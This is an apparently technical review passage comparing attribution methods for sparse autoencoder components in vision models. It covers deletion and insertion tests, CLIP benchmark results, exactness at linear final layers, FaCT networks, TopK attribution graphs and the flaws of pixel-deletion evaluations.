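Which attribution method does best depends on m, the number of components removed at a time. Ablation effects are perfect at m = 1 because they are computed by removing one component at a time, as the test does. Logit Lens is perfect at m = 2 because removing two components leaves one by itself, and Logit Lens is the output of a component by itself. A method can therefore do well because the test resembles its definition, which is weak evidence of how it would do under other removals, so a reported C-μFidelity is hard to interpret without the value of m.

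The correlation can be high even when the scores are the wrong size. Doubling every score leaves C-μFidelity unchanged. Adding the same number to every score also leaves it unchanged, because each set has the same number of components. Checking whether the scores predict how far the output will fall requires comparing the predicted and measured changes directly.

### Choices that change the result

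The results of these tests depend heavily on which output is recorded. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, ran both tests on SAEs for CLIP and similar models, but recorded the SAE's reconstruction error. They call the results "not very informative", because the directions were nearly perpendicular, which made activation a very good stand-in for attribution. If the directions in the example are perpendicular and have length 1, removing a component adds the square of its activation to the squared error. Removing the second or third component adds 4 and removing the first adds only 1, so energy, the worst score in the table, would perform best.

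Logits and probabilities can also give different curves. Suppose the St Bernard logit is 12 and the only other class has a logit of 2. If removing a component lowers the first logit to 7, the logit loses over 40% of its value, but the probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. A component for fur might raise the logits of all dog breeds equally, and removing it would then leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Probability is better for explaining why the network chose one breed over another, and the logit is better for finding what supports the class at all. Accuracy is coarser than both, since it changes only when another class overtakes the correct one. One can also record several outputs at once. The experiments in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blur the image patches where a component is active and record the true class's logit and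 probability, the margin, the confidence in the original top class, and whether the predicted class changes.

The test result also depends on whether components are ranked by signed or absolute scores. Act×Grad gives the third component −0.296, the largest absolute score. Ranking the same scores by absolute value would remove this component first and raise the deletion AUC from 0.364 to 0.720. Absolute rankings make sense when the aim is to find components that change the output in either direction, but then the test should record the size of the change, not only how far the output falls. Sobol indices have no sign, so ranking by them never separates components that raise the output from those that lower it.

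Signed rankings have a less obvious effect on insertion tests. The standard insertion AUC gives a higher score to rankings that start with components that make the model more confident than it is with the full vector. The order (1, 2, 3) scores higher than (2, 1, 3) partly because its outputs, 0.800 and 0.894, exceed the 0.667 that the full vector produces. If sufficiency means reproducing the model's output, however, overshooting is also an error. Measured by average distance from 0.667, (2, 1, 3) is the better ranking, at 0.098 compared with 0.120 for (1, 2, 3).

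The number of steps determines which part of the ranking affects the result. Dreyer and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients generally did best when they removed more components, so a test with fewer steps could favour a different method. Running through all 30,000 components would be worse, because inactive components score zero and a signed ranking puts them between the positive and the negative ones. The output would then stay the same for more than 29,900 steps, and the AUC would almost entirely reflect the output during those steps. The formula for the AUC also varies. Bhusal and colleagues use a plain sum for deletion but the trapezoidal rule for insertion, which gives the first and last points half weight.

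The last choice is whether the offset b and the reconstruction error ε stay in place. Fel and colleagues pass only the reconstruction to the later layers, so ε disappears before the first removal, which alone can change the prediction. Bhusal and colleagues took images that a network had classified correctly and replaced the activations with reconstructions from CRAFT. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. If a deletion curve starts from such a reconstruction, the predictions for most of the images have already changed before any component is removed.

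Keeping the reconstruction error ε can reverse the result of an insertion test. Suppose the example also has an error of length 2, perpendicular to the text and to all three components. Without the error, the order (1, 2, 3) scores higher than (2, 1, 3), 0.787 to 0.720, as before. With it, the first component's small activation becomes a disadvantage, because the vector also contains the error. The output with only the first component inserted falls from 0.800 to 0.358, while the output with only the second falls from 0.600 to 0.424. The order (2, 1, 3) now scores higher, 0.549 to 0.526, even though Act×Grad would still rank the first component above the second.

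Keeping b or ε also means the cosine is normally still defined after every component is removed. If only b remains, the output for a given text is the same for every image. If ε remains too, the output differs between images, and a high value would mean that the SAE left out something the model uses. Dreyer and colleagues include both terms in their equation for the SAE, but they don't say in their description of the tests whether either is kept. Anyone comparing new AUCs with theirs would have to find that out first.

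## Which attribution methods do best on vision models

The CLIP benchmark by Dreyer and colleagues is the most direct comparison of attribution methods on SAE components. Gradient-based rankings did best overall. Activation times Logit Lens came close to them on deletion, and plain Logit Lens did best when the other scores came from unrelated images. Researchers who studied other vision models also found activation alone to be a poor guide, though few compared gradient methods with one another.

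### The CLIP benchmark

The main test used ViT-L/14, the second largest CLIP model in the study, with the 30,000-component SAE and the 5,000 photographs described earlier. None of these photographs were in the SAE's training data. They come from ImageNet's first 100 classes, all of them animals and mostly birds and reptiles, so the results may not carry over to vehicles or furniture.

Dreyer and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the ten components to delete or insert: Act×Grad, Integrated Gradients, activation times Logit Lens, Logit Lens alone, Energy, and a random order of the active components. They express similarity as a percentage, so an AUC of 20 means an average similarity of 0.20 over the steps. On deletion, where lower is better, Logit Lens scored 20.02 and the random order scored 25 to 26. On insertion, where higher is better, the random order scored only 9.96. The standard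 errors over the nine subsets of photographs were 0.01, far smaller than these differences.

Logit Lens scored 20.02 with both local scores and class averages, because its score for a component is the same on every image. It may have been at a disadvantage, since Dreyer and colleagues restricted the random order to active components but mention no such restriction for Logit Lens. If its ranking covered all 30,000 components, some of the ten removed could have been inactive, and removing those would have changed nothing.

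Dreyer and colleagues claim more for Act×Grad in their main text than their appendix supports. In the main text, they write that Act×Grad "consistently" caused the largest drop in deletion and the fastest recovery in insertion. In the appendix, which adds the other CLIP models, they report that activation times Logit Lens did about as well as both gradient methods on deletion, though often worse on insertion. Integrated Gradients generally did best when they removed more components. The evidence therefore supports using a gradient method, but the main reason to choose Act×Grad over Integrated Gradients is that it needs less compute.

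### Why the product does worse on insertion

Activation times Logit Lens lacks Act×Grad's correction for overlap with the whole embedding. This correction is fairly small in CLIP, so the two rankings should often agree. Random deletions left an average similarity of about 0.25, so the full output's similarity is probably not much higher. That would make the correction only about a quarter of the overlap, compared with two thirds in the three-component example.

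Where they disagree, large components are the likely reason, because a component that makes up much of the embedding usually overlaps heavily with it. Suppose the output is 0.27 and two components have these values:

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Size relative to the embedding | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Logit Lens score | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Overlap with the embedding | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Size × Logit Lens | 0.080 | 0.050 |
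| Act×Grad | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| Output after deleting only this component | 0.230 | 0.229 |
| Output after inserting only this component | 0.20 | 0.25 |

If the final layers scale both directions equally, activation times Logit Lens ranks A first, while Act×Grad ranks B first. The choice hardly matters on deletion, because removing either component lowers the output by about 0.04. It matters much more on insertion, where the output for a component alone, without the offset or reconstruction error, is its Logit Lens score. The numbers are invented, but they show how two rankings can tie on deletion and differ on insertion, as they often did in the benchmark.

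Energy's odd first step in ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-H/14 may come from a component that many photographs share, such as one for photographic style. This component would lengthen the embedding without turning it towards the class name, much as the third component did in the worked example. An insertion test that adds such a component first starts with an embedding that contains almost no information about the class.

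Dreyer and colleagues still use activation when they search for components with unexpected meanings. They keep components whose average activation is above 3.0 on the 20 images that activate them most, which is a reasonable way to shorten a list of candidates. They can't use gradients at this stage because, without a particular text, there is no output to take the gradient of.

It is less clear why Integrated Gradients does better when more components are removed. One likely reason is that each removal takes the vector further from the point where Act×Grad measures the slopes, while the Integrated Gradients path includes states closer to those reached late in a deletion test. However, the earlier cosine calculation showed that the two methods rank components identically if the whole vector shrinks in proportion. If all the components moved together in the benchmark, the different results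 suggest that the offset, the reconstruction error or both stayed fixed.

### Averages over the wrong images

The ranking of the methods changed when Dreyer and colleagues ran the global test with scores averaged over 500 random images instead of class averages. Every method that depends on the reference images did much worse, and Logit Lens clearly did best.

Logit Lens uses no reference images, so its ranking of features stayed the same, and the other methods fell behind it because they got worse. For ViT-L/14, their deletion AUCs must have risen above 20.02.

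The rarity of each class probably explains much of this. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random sample of 500 photographs averages half a photograph per class, and about 60% of the classes don't appear. For example, a component for the class "tench", a freshwater fish, might score 0.05 on photographs of tench and zero on everything else, while a water component scores only 0.001 but on a fifth of all photographs. If one of the 500 photographs shows a tench, the tench component averages 0.0001 and the water component 0.0002, so the water component ranks higher even though its effect on a tench photograph is 50 times smaller. If none of them shows a tench, the tench component averages zero.

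Multiplying Logit Lens by activation doesn't help, because the average activation of the tench component is also close to zero. Logit Lens by itself avoids the problem because it compares the component's direction with the word "tench", regardless of how often the component is active.

The result matters most for auditing a class without photographs of it, where Logit Lens is the best-supported of these methods. If photographs of the class are available, the gradient methods are better, and local scores need no reference set. The reversal also makes published global rankings hard to interpret unless the researchers state which images they averaged over.

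### Evidence from other image models

The closest counterpart to the CLIP benchmark for comparing gradient methods directly is an experiment on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) removed or restored concepts in one layer and measured how well the vectors in a later layer aligned with one of that later layer's concepts. They compared Integrated Gradients with activation times gradient, SHAP, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two pass credit backwards through the network by fixed rules. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, Integrated Gradients produced the steepest fall in alignment when concepts were removed and the fastest rise when they were restored.

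The larger lead for Integrated Gradients would make sense in this setting, because many units between two layers of ResNet-50 output zero when their input is negative. The slope at the full activation can therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of several removals. By contrast, CLIP's final class token passes through only a normalisation and a matrix multiplication. But the test may also favour Integrated Gradients, because its path runs between the full reconstruction and a vector of zeros, which are also the endpoints of the deletion and insertion curves.

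For the concepts in this experiment, Kim and colleagues grouped similar activation vectors and used the centre of each group. They chose this method after trying SAEs, because in six of the eight layers they measured, the SAE's reconstruction error was longer than the activation vector, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been closer. The output was not a class score, so the result supports Integrated Gradients for tracing one concept to another and only indirectly for explaining a prediction.

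In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared contributions with activations on a larger scale. They used Integrated Gradients to compute how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the top class on 50,000 photographs, where a channel produces one map of activations over the image. They then trained one SAE on these contributions and another on the activations. For each class, they took the SAE component that best tracked the class and either removed the channels with the largest weights in it or kept only those channels.

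Selecting channels by contribution worked better in both directions than selecting them by activation. For the class "black widow", a spider, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Contribution also beat activation in ViT-B, a vision transformer, though removing channels had less effect there than in ResNet-50. Part of the advantage is built in, because a contribution to the top class already carries information about which class the network chose. That is a good reason to use the output when scoring components, but it doesn't settle which output-based score to use. The experiment also removed whole channels, not SAE components.

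Some researchers use activation times gradient on SAE components without testing the ranking by deletion. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, work with SAEs on image patches, where one component can be active in many places. They add up the absolute scores over the selected patches:

σⱼ = Σₚ |aₚⱼ · ∂y/∂aₚⱼ|

Here p is a patch, aₚⱼ is the component's activation there, and y is the activation of a component in a second SAE, on the class token. The absolute values stop a positive effect in one patch from cancelling a negative effect in another, but they also mean that a component that pushes y down can rank as high as one that pushes it up. When Gu and colleagues edited the patches along the directions of the top components, y responded more consistently than when they followed the raw gradient. This suggests that the top components can control y.

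*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) combined SAE activations and gradients to correct maps of the image regions that matter to a prediction. The corrected maps did better on faithfulness tests with chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs. This improvement suggests that the component scores are not mostly noise. However, a good map can come from a poor ranking of components, since many components are active in the same place.

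### Influence through training examples

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text, such as the answer to a question about a photograph. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks SAE components in two small vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B. The SAE covers both image patches and words. Unlike the other scores in this section, the paper's score starts from the model's training examples.

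Suppose the model answers "red" to a question about a car. Act×Grad would score the components active on this photograph and question. Yao and colleagues first estimate how much a training example affected the answer:

I = −g⋆ᵀ C⁻¹ gᵢ

The vector g⋆ is the gradient of the model's loss on the car question with respect to the weights after the SAE, and gᵢ is the same gradient for training example i. The matrix C describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. The result estimates how the loss on the car question would change if training had given example i slightly more weight. Each component then gets a share of this influence:

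Aᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ · ∂I/∂rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the activation of component j on the training example. (With several words and patches, one adds up the shares over all of them.) The formula has the same shape as Act×Grad, but the activation belongs to another image and the gradient is that of the influence. A component for red paint can therefore score highly because it was active in training examples that taught the model to name colours. If a component is inactive in those examples, it scores zero, even if it is strongly active on the photograph of the car.

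To test the influence ranking, Yao and colleagues added up the scores over a set of retrieved training examples, then either removed the top components or kept only those. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations in photographs, removing the 256 components ranked highest changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active. Keeping only the top 64 preserved 75.0% of its original answers, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most active. The influence ranking also generally did better than ranking by activity with Qwen, and on image captions and chest X-rays.

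All four percentages match whole-number counts out of 60 (23, 5, 45 and 29), so the test may have had only 60 questions. Even then, chance would be unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The results also suggest a lot of redundancy. The top 256 components include the top 64. If both tests used the same questions, for at least 36.7% of them the top 64 components were enough to give the original answer, yet removing all 256 didn't change it. Similarly, a network can recognise the St Bernard by either its muzzle or its coat. Some of these cases could be luck, since many GQA questions have only two plausible answers.

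Yao and colleagues did not compare their ranking with Act×Grad on the test image. They compared it with rankings by activation and by how often a component is active, and with a random order. None of these baselines uses the model's output, so the advantage could come from the gradient rather than the training examples. The influence score also takes much more computation, because it requires gradients for many training examples and an approximation of C. The experiment gives no reason to prefer the score to Act×Grad for finding which components drive a prediction, but the score is useful for connecting the prediction to the training data.

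It is also unclear how much of the ranking concerns vision. When Yao and colleagues removed the image and recomputed the scores, the sizes of the component scores still had rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 with the originals across six combinations of model and dataset, but the order of the training examples largely reversed, with correlations of −0.80 to −0.56. They conclude that the model's concepts stay fairly stable while the training examples behind them change. Some of the top components may instead deal with the wording of the question or the form of the answer. Before fine-tuning, Gemma scored zero on GQA unless the prompt was written for the task, so fine-tuning probably taught it what kind of answer to give. Removing a component that carries this knowledge could change the model's answer about a red car without affecting what it recognised in the photograph.

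## Where scores are exact, and how depth changes this

Attribution methods disagree mainly because components interact on the way to the output. Components don't interact if only a linear layer follows them. For that case, Fel and colleagues proved that four methods give the best possible results on deletion, insertion and C-μFidelity tests. The methods are Act×Grad (which they call Gradient×Input), Integrated Gradients, the ablation effect (Occlusion) and RISE, which averages the output over random partial removals. The proof does not apply to components in the middle of a network, where many non-linear layers follow.

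### When only a linear layer follows

Many image classifiers end in a linear layer. It computes the logit for a class by multiplying each entry of the activation vector x by a learned weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. If w is the vector of weights, replacing x with the SAE sum gives

y = Σⱼ cⱼ + constant, where cⱼ = aⱼ(w·vⱼ)

The constant includes the effects of the offset b and the reconstruction error ε, which removing components does not change. Setting component j to zero therefore lowers the logit by cⱼ, regardless of which other components are present.

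In the deletion test, the logit after n removals has fallen by the sum of the n removed contributions, so it is lowest when those are the n largest. Removing components in descending order of contribution meets this condition at every step, so no other order gives a lower logit at any step or a lower AUC. The same argument works for insertion, where the logit after n steps is the constant plus the sum of the n restored contributions. Fel and colleagues reach this result through matroid theory, which describes problems where taking the best item at each step also gives the best total.

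For C-μFidelity, removing a set S of m components lowers the logit by exactly the sum of cⱼ over S. If each score has the form Rⱼ = αcⱼ + γ, with α positive, the scores in S sum to α times that drop, plus mγ. With m fixed, all the points lie on a rising straight line, so the correlation is 1.

It remains to check what each method computes:

| Method | Score when a linear layer follows | Always the best order? |
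|---|---|---|
| Act×Grad | cⱼ | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients, from a baseline of zero | cⱼ | Yes |
| Ablation effect | cⱼ | Yes |
| Shapley value, with zero for absent components | cⱼ | Yes |
| RISE | ½cⱼ + a constant | Yes |
| Gradient alone | w·vⱼ | No |
| Sobol index | cⱼ² / Σᵢ cᵢ² | No |

The gradient is w·vⱼ everywhere, so multiplying it by the activation gives cⱼ, and averaging it along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, changes nothing. The appendix of Fel and colleagues gives ½cⱼ for Integrated Gradients, a slip that doesn't affect the ranking. RISE multiplies the activations by random numbers between 0 and 1 and averages the output over runs in which component j keeps its full activation. The other components keep half of theirs on average, which produces the constant. In practice RISE uses a limited number of runs, so its scores are somewhat noisy.

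The gradient alone does not depend on how active the component is, and the Sobol index does not depend on the sign of the contribution. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies with noise added to the activations. Because the gradient is constant, VarGrad gives every component a score of zero.

In the earlier three-component example, suppose the output is the plain product of x and t instead of their cosine. The contributions are then 0.8, 1.2 and 0, and Act×Grad, the ablation effect and the Shapley value all equal these contributions. Deleting the components in the order (2, 1, 3) gives outputs of 2.0, 0.8, 0 and 0, which average 0.7, while the next best order averages 0.8. The order (2, 1, 3) is also the best for insertion.

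The guarantee applies to logits but not to probabilities, which also depend on the logits of the other classes. It covers only the order of the components, so an SAE that divides x into meaningless parts would also satisfy the theorem.

### How close CLIP's last step comes

CLIP's output is a cosine, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the worked example shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail for a cosine. With the cosine as output, the best order was (2, 1, 3) for deletion and (1, 2, 3) for insertion, which cannot happen when contributions add.

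The departure from the linear case is limited, however. If the LayerNorm bias is small enough to ignore, the formula from the earlier derivation can be written as

y = Σᵢ aᵢ‖v̄ᵢ‖(pᵢ·t) / (‖q‖‖t‖)

where q is the embedding before the division by length. The top of the fraction is a sum of separate contributions, as in a linear layer. Components interact only through ‖q‖, the length of the embedding.

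Removing components that are perpendicular to the rest of the embedding and account for 20% of its squared length shortens the embedding by about 11%, so the output is 12% higher than if only the numerator had changed. This error can reorder components with similar scores, but it is unlikely to hide one that dominates the output. That may be why simple scores such as activation times Logit Lens did well on deletion in the CLIP benchmark. The small error also means that the benchmark tested the methods near the case where they must agree.

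### Earlier layers are harder

Fel and colleagues also ran the three tests at four depths of ResNet-50, from its second block to its fifth. They compared eight attribution methods, and the average results on all three tests improved towards the end of the network. Their components came from non-negative matrix factorisation, not an SAE. This method writes activation vectors as sums of parts with no negative entries.

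The result fits the theorem because the two steps after the last block, average pooling and a linear layer, are both linear. But the signal from an earlier block passes through many units that output zero when their input is negative. Removing one component can switch such a unit on or off, which changes how much the other components matter.

Part of the trend may come from the quality of the components, which Fel and colleagues found was also better in the last block by several measures, including reconstruction. Because the later layers received only reconstructions, a poor reconstruction could lower the whole insertion curve even if the ranking was good. C-μFidelity depends less on reconstruction quality because it compares predicted changes with measured ones, so its decline in earlier blocks is better evidence that the scores themselves get worse.

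Act×Grad is therefore guaranteed to pass a deletion or insertion test at the final layer. It would tie with Integrated Gradients there, so the result can't help anyone choose between the two methods for the middle of the network. *ConSim* (2025) uses Act×Grad because of the theorem and because the method is simple and fast. The theorem is a sound reason to use it at the penultimate layer, but not at earlier ones.

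A test with a newly trained linear classifier has the same limitation. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE whose components several vision models share, then fits a single linear layer to classify ImageNet photographs. Keeping only ten shared components gave the same predicted class as the full set on 62–88% of images, depending on the model. Removing those ten instead gave the same class on 26–48%. The ten components therefore carry much of what the classifier uses. But every component's contribution to a linear classifier can be computed exactly, so the test doesn't show whether attribution scores would work on the non-linear layers of the original models.

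Being close to the output doesn't make scores exact if the components are in vectors the final layer doesn't use. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes a test on a vision transformer whose components came from the image patches, while the final layer used only the class token. Insertion scored 0.98 and deletion 0.02 (higher is better for both). Removing patch components hardly changed the logits because the class token still carried information from the original run. That information could also account for much of the insertion score, since the network may recognise the image before any components are restored. So neither score is good evidence about the ranking of components.

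### FaCT: a network built so that contributions add up

Another approach is to change the network so that contributions add up at any depth. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, did this for image classifiers by combining an SAE with B-cos layers. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by weights, adds a bias and often sets negative results to zero. A B-cos layer has no bias. It scales each weight vector w to length 1 and computes

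output = (w·x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where B is a fixed setting. The cosine makes the output large only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights.

For a given image, the cosine is a fixed number, so each output of a B-cos layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. A chain of these layers is also a weighted sum, because the weights of successive layers multiply together. The weights differ from image to image, which allows the network to be non-linear.

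The SAE becomes part of the network, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction. It uses the TopK rule and has no offset. The logit for a class is therefore

y = Σⱼ Σₚ Wₚⱼ aₚⱼ

where aₚⱼ is the activation of component j at position p, and Wₚⱼ is the combined weight for this image. Adding the terms for component j over all positions gives its contribution. The later layers never receive ε, and there are no biases, so the contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one photograph of a school bus, a component for yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. The same method can divide a component's activation among the pixels of the image, or among the components of an earlier SAE.

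Parchami-Araghi and colleagues inserted SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 components into B-cos networks already trained on ImageNet, keeping the networks' weights fixed. Inserting the SAEs reduced accuracy by less than 3% and added little computation. A DenseNet-121, for example, took at most 112 seconds to process 50,000 images with an SAE, compared with 104 seconds without one.

They then ran deletion tests on 50 ImageNet classes, with eight photographs per class. Removing components in order of their contributions lowered both the top logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of the gradient alone or Sobol indices. The advantage was largest in the earlier blocks, which the theorem does not cover.

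However, these baselines are weak. The gradient alone doesn't account for activation, and the Sobol indices were rough estimates. *CRAFT* had used a sampling setting of 32 for its few components per class. With thousands of components, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had to reduce it to 4, which still took more than 32,000 runs per image. They don't mention Act×Grad or Integrated Gradients among the baselines. The test therefore shows that the contributions are informative, but not that they beat the best methods for ordinary networks.

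In the second of DenseNet-121's four blocks, accuracy collapsed after a few removals. The cause was a small set of components that are active on every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these represent the average activation vector, which an SAE with no offset must build from components. Removing them would disturb every image in much the same way, so the collapse is weak evidence of what distinguishes a school bus from a volleyball. When they repeated the test without removing these components, the sudden drop disappeared, but ranking by contribution still did best. This control is more convincing than the original curve because it tests the components that vary between images.

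FaCT's contributions describe the rebuilt network. An ordinary ResNet-50 has different layers and weights, and its later layers receive the full activation vector instead of a reconstruction. If the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies a basketball game as volleyball, a FaCT network's contributions can't establish why, even if the FaCT network makes the same error.

Contributions that add up to the logit also don't necessarily equal ablation effects, because the combined weights depend on the activations and change when a component is removed. Suppose a single B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) receives two components with activations 3 and 4. The cosine between weights and input is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first component contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But removing the second component raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so its ablation effect is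 −1.2 even though its contribution is 0.

Requiring contributions to sum to the logit is a weak test, because dividing the logit equally among all active components would also pass it, without using any information about what the network does with them. FaCT therefore still needs the deletion tests, even though its contributions follow from the network's own equations.

### Why first-order predictions fail between layers

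Researchers also use gradients to predict how a component in one layer affects components in a later layer. An attribution graph collects these predictions. These predictions can fail badly if the later SAE uses the TopK rule, as Li (2026) found in small language models (*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*).

A small change can make the TopK rule select different components. Suppose that k = 2 and three components have pre-activations (values before the rule applies) of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The rule keeps the two largest, so the activations are 5.0, 3.0 and 0. If removing a component in the previous layer lowers the second pre-activation to 2.8, the rule selects the third component instead, and the activations become 5.0, 0 and 2.9.

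A standard attribution graph predicts 5.0, 2.8 and 0. Its gradient for the second component is right, but the prediction holds only if the same components stay active. Changing one pre-activation by 0.2 changed two activations by about 3 each.

Such changes are common. Li studied five published pairs of TopK SAEs in successive layers of Pythia models. Setting one active component to zero changed which components were selected in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Even reducing its activation by 10% did so in 19–25% of cases. When zeroing a component changed the selection, the components that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations.

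Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every pre-activation, including those of inactive components, and then applies the TopK rule again. A component's margin is how far its pre-activation must move before the component enters or leaves the selection. The margin graph is exact if the layers between the two SAEs respond linearly to the removal, the same condition that makes attribution scores exact at the end of an image classifier.

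Selecting again still removed most of the error in real layers, which are not linear. Li divided the size of the error by the size of the true change, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121. The advantage shrank when more components were removed together, which matters for deletion tests because they remove many. With all 16 active components removed, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Integrated Gradients followed by a new selection had an error of 0.124, but required extra gradient calculations.

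Better predictions of the activations did not give better predictions of the output. Li tested this on sentences in which the model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. The output was the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect forms. Li wrote each set of predicted activations back into the model, kept the old reconstruction error ε, and compared the resulting change in output with the true change. The average errors over 4,893 interventions were:

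| Activations written back into the model | Average error in the output |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Original activations (predicting no change) | 0.237 |
| Exact activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

In the third row, even the exact activations predicted the output worse than assuming no change, so the margin graph's remaining errors can't be the main cause of the poor predictions. When one component replaces another, the SAE's sum swaps one direction for another, even though the model's activation vector may hardly move. The reconstruction error ε then has to change too, and it cancels much of the swap. Keeping the old ε removes this cancellation. Across the five pairs, the typical change produced by the swapped components was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation vector.

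The standard graph therefore does better on the output partly because it leaves out the swap. A method can be good at identifying which components become active but bad at estimating how the output changes, or vice versa. This evidence comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

Attribution methods should avoid passing a prediction through an intermediate SAE. When Li predicted activations two layers ahead, going through the middle SAE's components gave an error of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Following the model's own activation vector through both layers gave an error of 0.053. Act×Grad also follows the model's own activations when it scores a component directly against the model's output, so changes in which components later SAEs select can't affect it. It can still be wrong because the slope changes. To find only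 the effect of a few removals, running the model again gives the exact answer. For 48 interventions on a fast graphics processor, this took less than a third of the margin graph's time.

How far these results carry over to vision depends on the later components and on what the researchers measure. Li also tested an SAE that keeps every positive value instead of the k largest. Its activations reach zero without a jump, and the standard graph's error was only 0.075. The alignment measure that Kim and colleagues used in ResNet-50 also changes smoothly, so it avoids the jumps.

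Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, predict one component's activation from another's in vision transformers. They use cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the outputs of several layers. For a single image, they score the link from component s to a later component t as aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ, the first-order estimate used in standard attribution graphs.

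Links that hold across images can also be computed from the transcoder's weights and how often two components are active together. When the ten components with the strongest links for each of 50 ImageNet classes were replaced with their average activations, accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in CLIP, from 70% to 44% in a transformer trained on labelled images, and from 76% to 62% in DINO, a model trained without labels. Replacing random components raised CLIP's accuracy to 66%, so differences of a few percentage points may be noise, but the drop in CLIP is far larger than that. The links across images clearly identify components that matter before the final layer.

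This doesn't validate the first-order scores for single images. Chen and colleagues tested those separately by keeping or removing whole networks of linked components. The transcoders did better than SAEs on that test in all three models. However, such a network can preserve the output even if some of its links are wrong.

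## Faults found in pixel-deletion tests

Deletion and insertion tests on components are based on older tests on pixels. A saliency map gives each pixel an attribution score, and researchers delete pixels in order of score by painting over them with a fill value, such as black or the average colour. Years of work on these tests have exposed several faults, some specific to pixels and others common to any test that removes part of a network's input or internal activations.

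### Edited images are unlike the training data

A photograph of a St Bernard with thousands of black pixels scattered over it is unlike anything in the network's training set. If the St Bernard score falls, the network may have lost the evidence it relied on, or it may be failing because the image is strange. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs edited in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there.

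ROAR (Remove and Retrain) is a proposed fix for pixel-deletion tests. It computes a map for every training and test image, paints over the highest-scoring pixels, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. On this test, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were no better than random choice at finding the informative pixels. ROAR takes a lot of computation, because five levels of deletion with five networks each require 25 trainings for every method and dataset. The retrained networks also differ from the one the maps explain. If two cues are redundant and one is deleted, a new network can learn to use the other, so accuracy may hold up even though the original network relied on the deleted cue.

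ROAD (Remove and Debias) avoids retraining by making the edit hard to notice. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) replace each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and add a little noise. The four direct neighbours have weights of 1/6 and the diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the missing pixels together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining. When they deleted the most important pixels first, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a fixed fill. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD's way of filling in pixels works only on images, because it relies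 on neighbouring pixels being alike.

More recent evidence weakens both repairs. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred the attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. This alone doesn't prove the scores wrong, because blurring might make a noisy ranking more accurate. But they also deleted pixels at random, which involves no ranking. Retrained accuracy on bird photographs was 71% after they deleted a random half of the pixels, but 28% after they deleted one random rectangle of the same area. A good score may therefore partly reflect how compact the deleted regions are.

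Two other repairs don't change the network. One, *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), gives unfamiliar images less weight by multiplying the network's output on each edited image by an inlier score. The score is 1 if the image looks as familiar as the original and 0 if it looks no more familiar than a fully grey one. This requires training a separate detector, which measures familiarity by how closely an image resembles its nearest class. Deleting the dog from a photo of one therefore lowers the inlier score too, so the correction can't fully separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of lost evidence.

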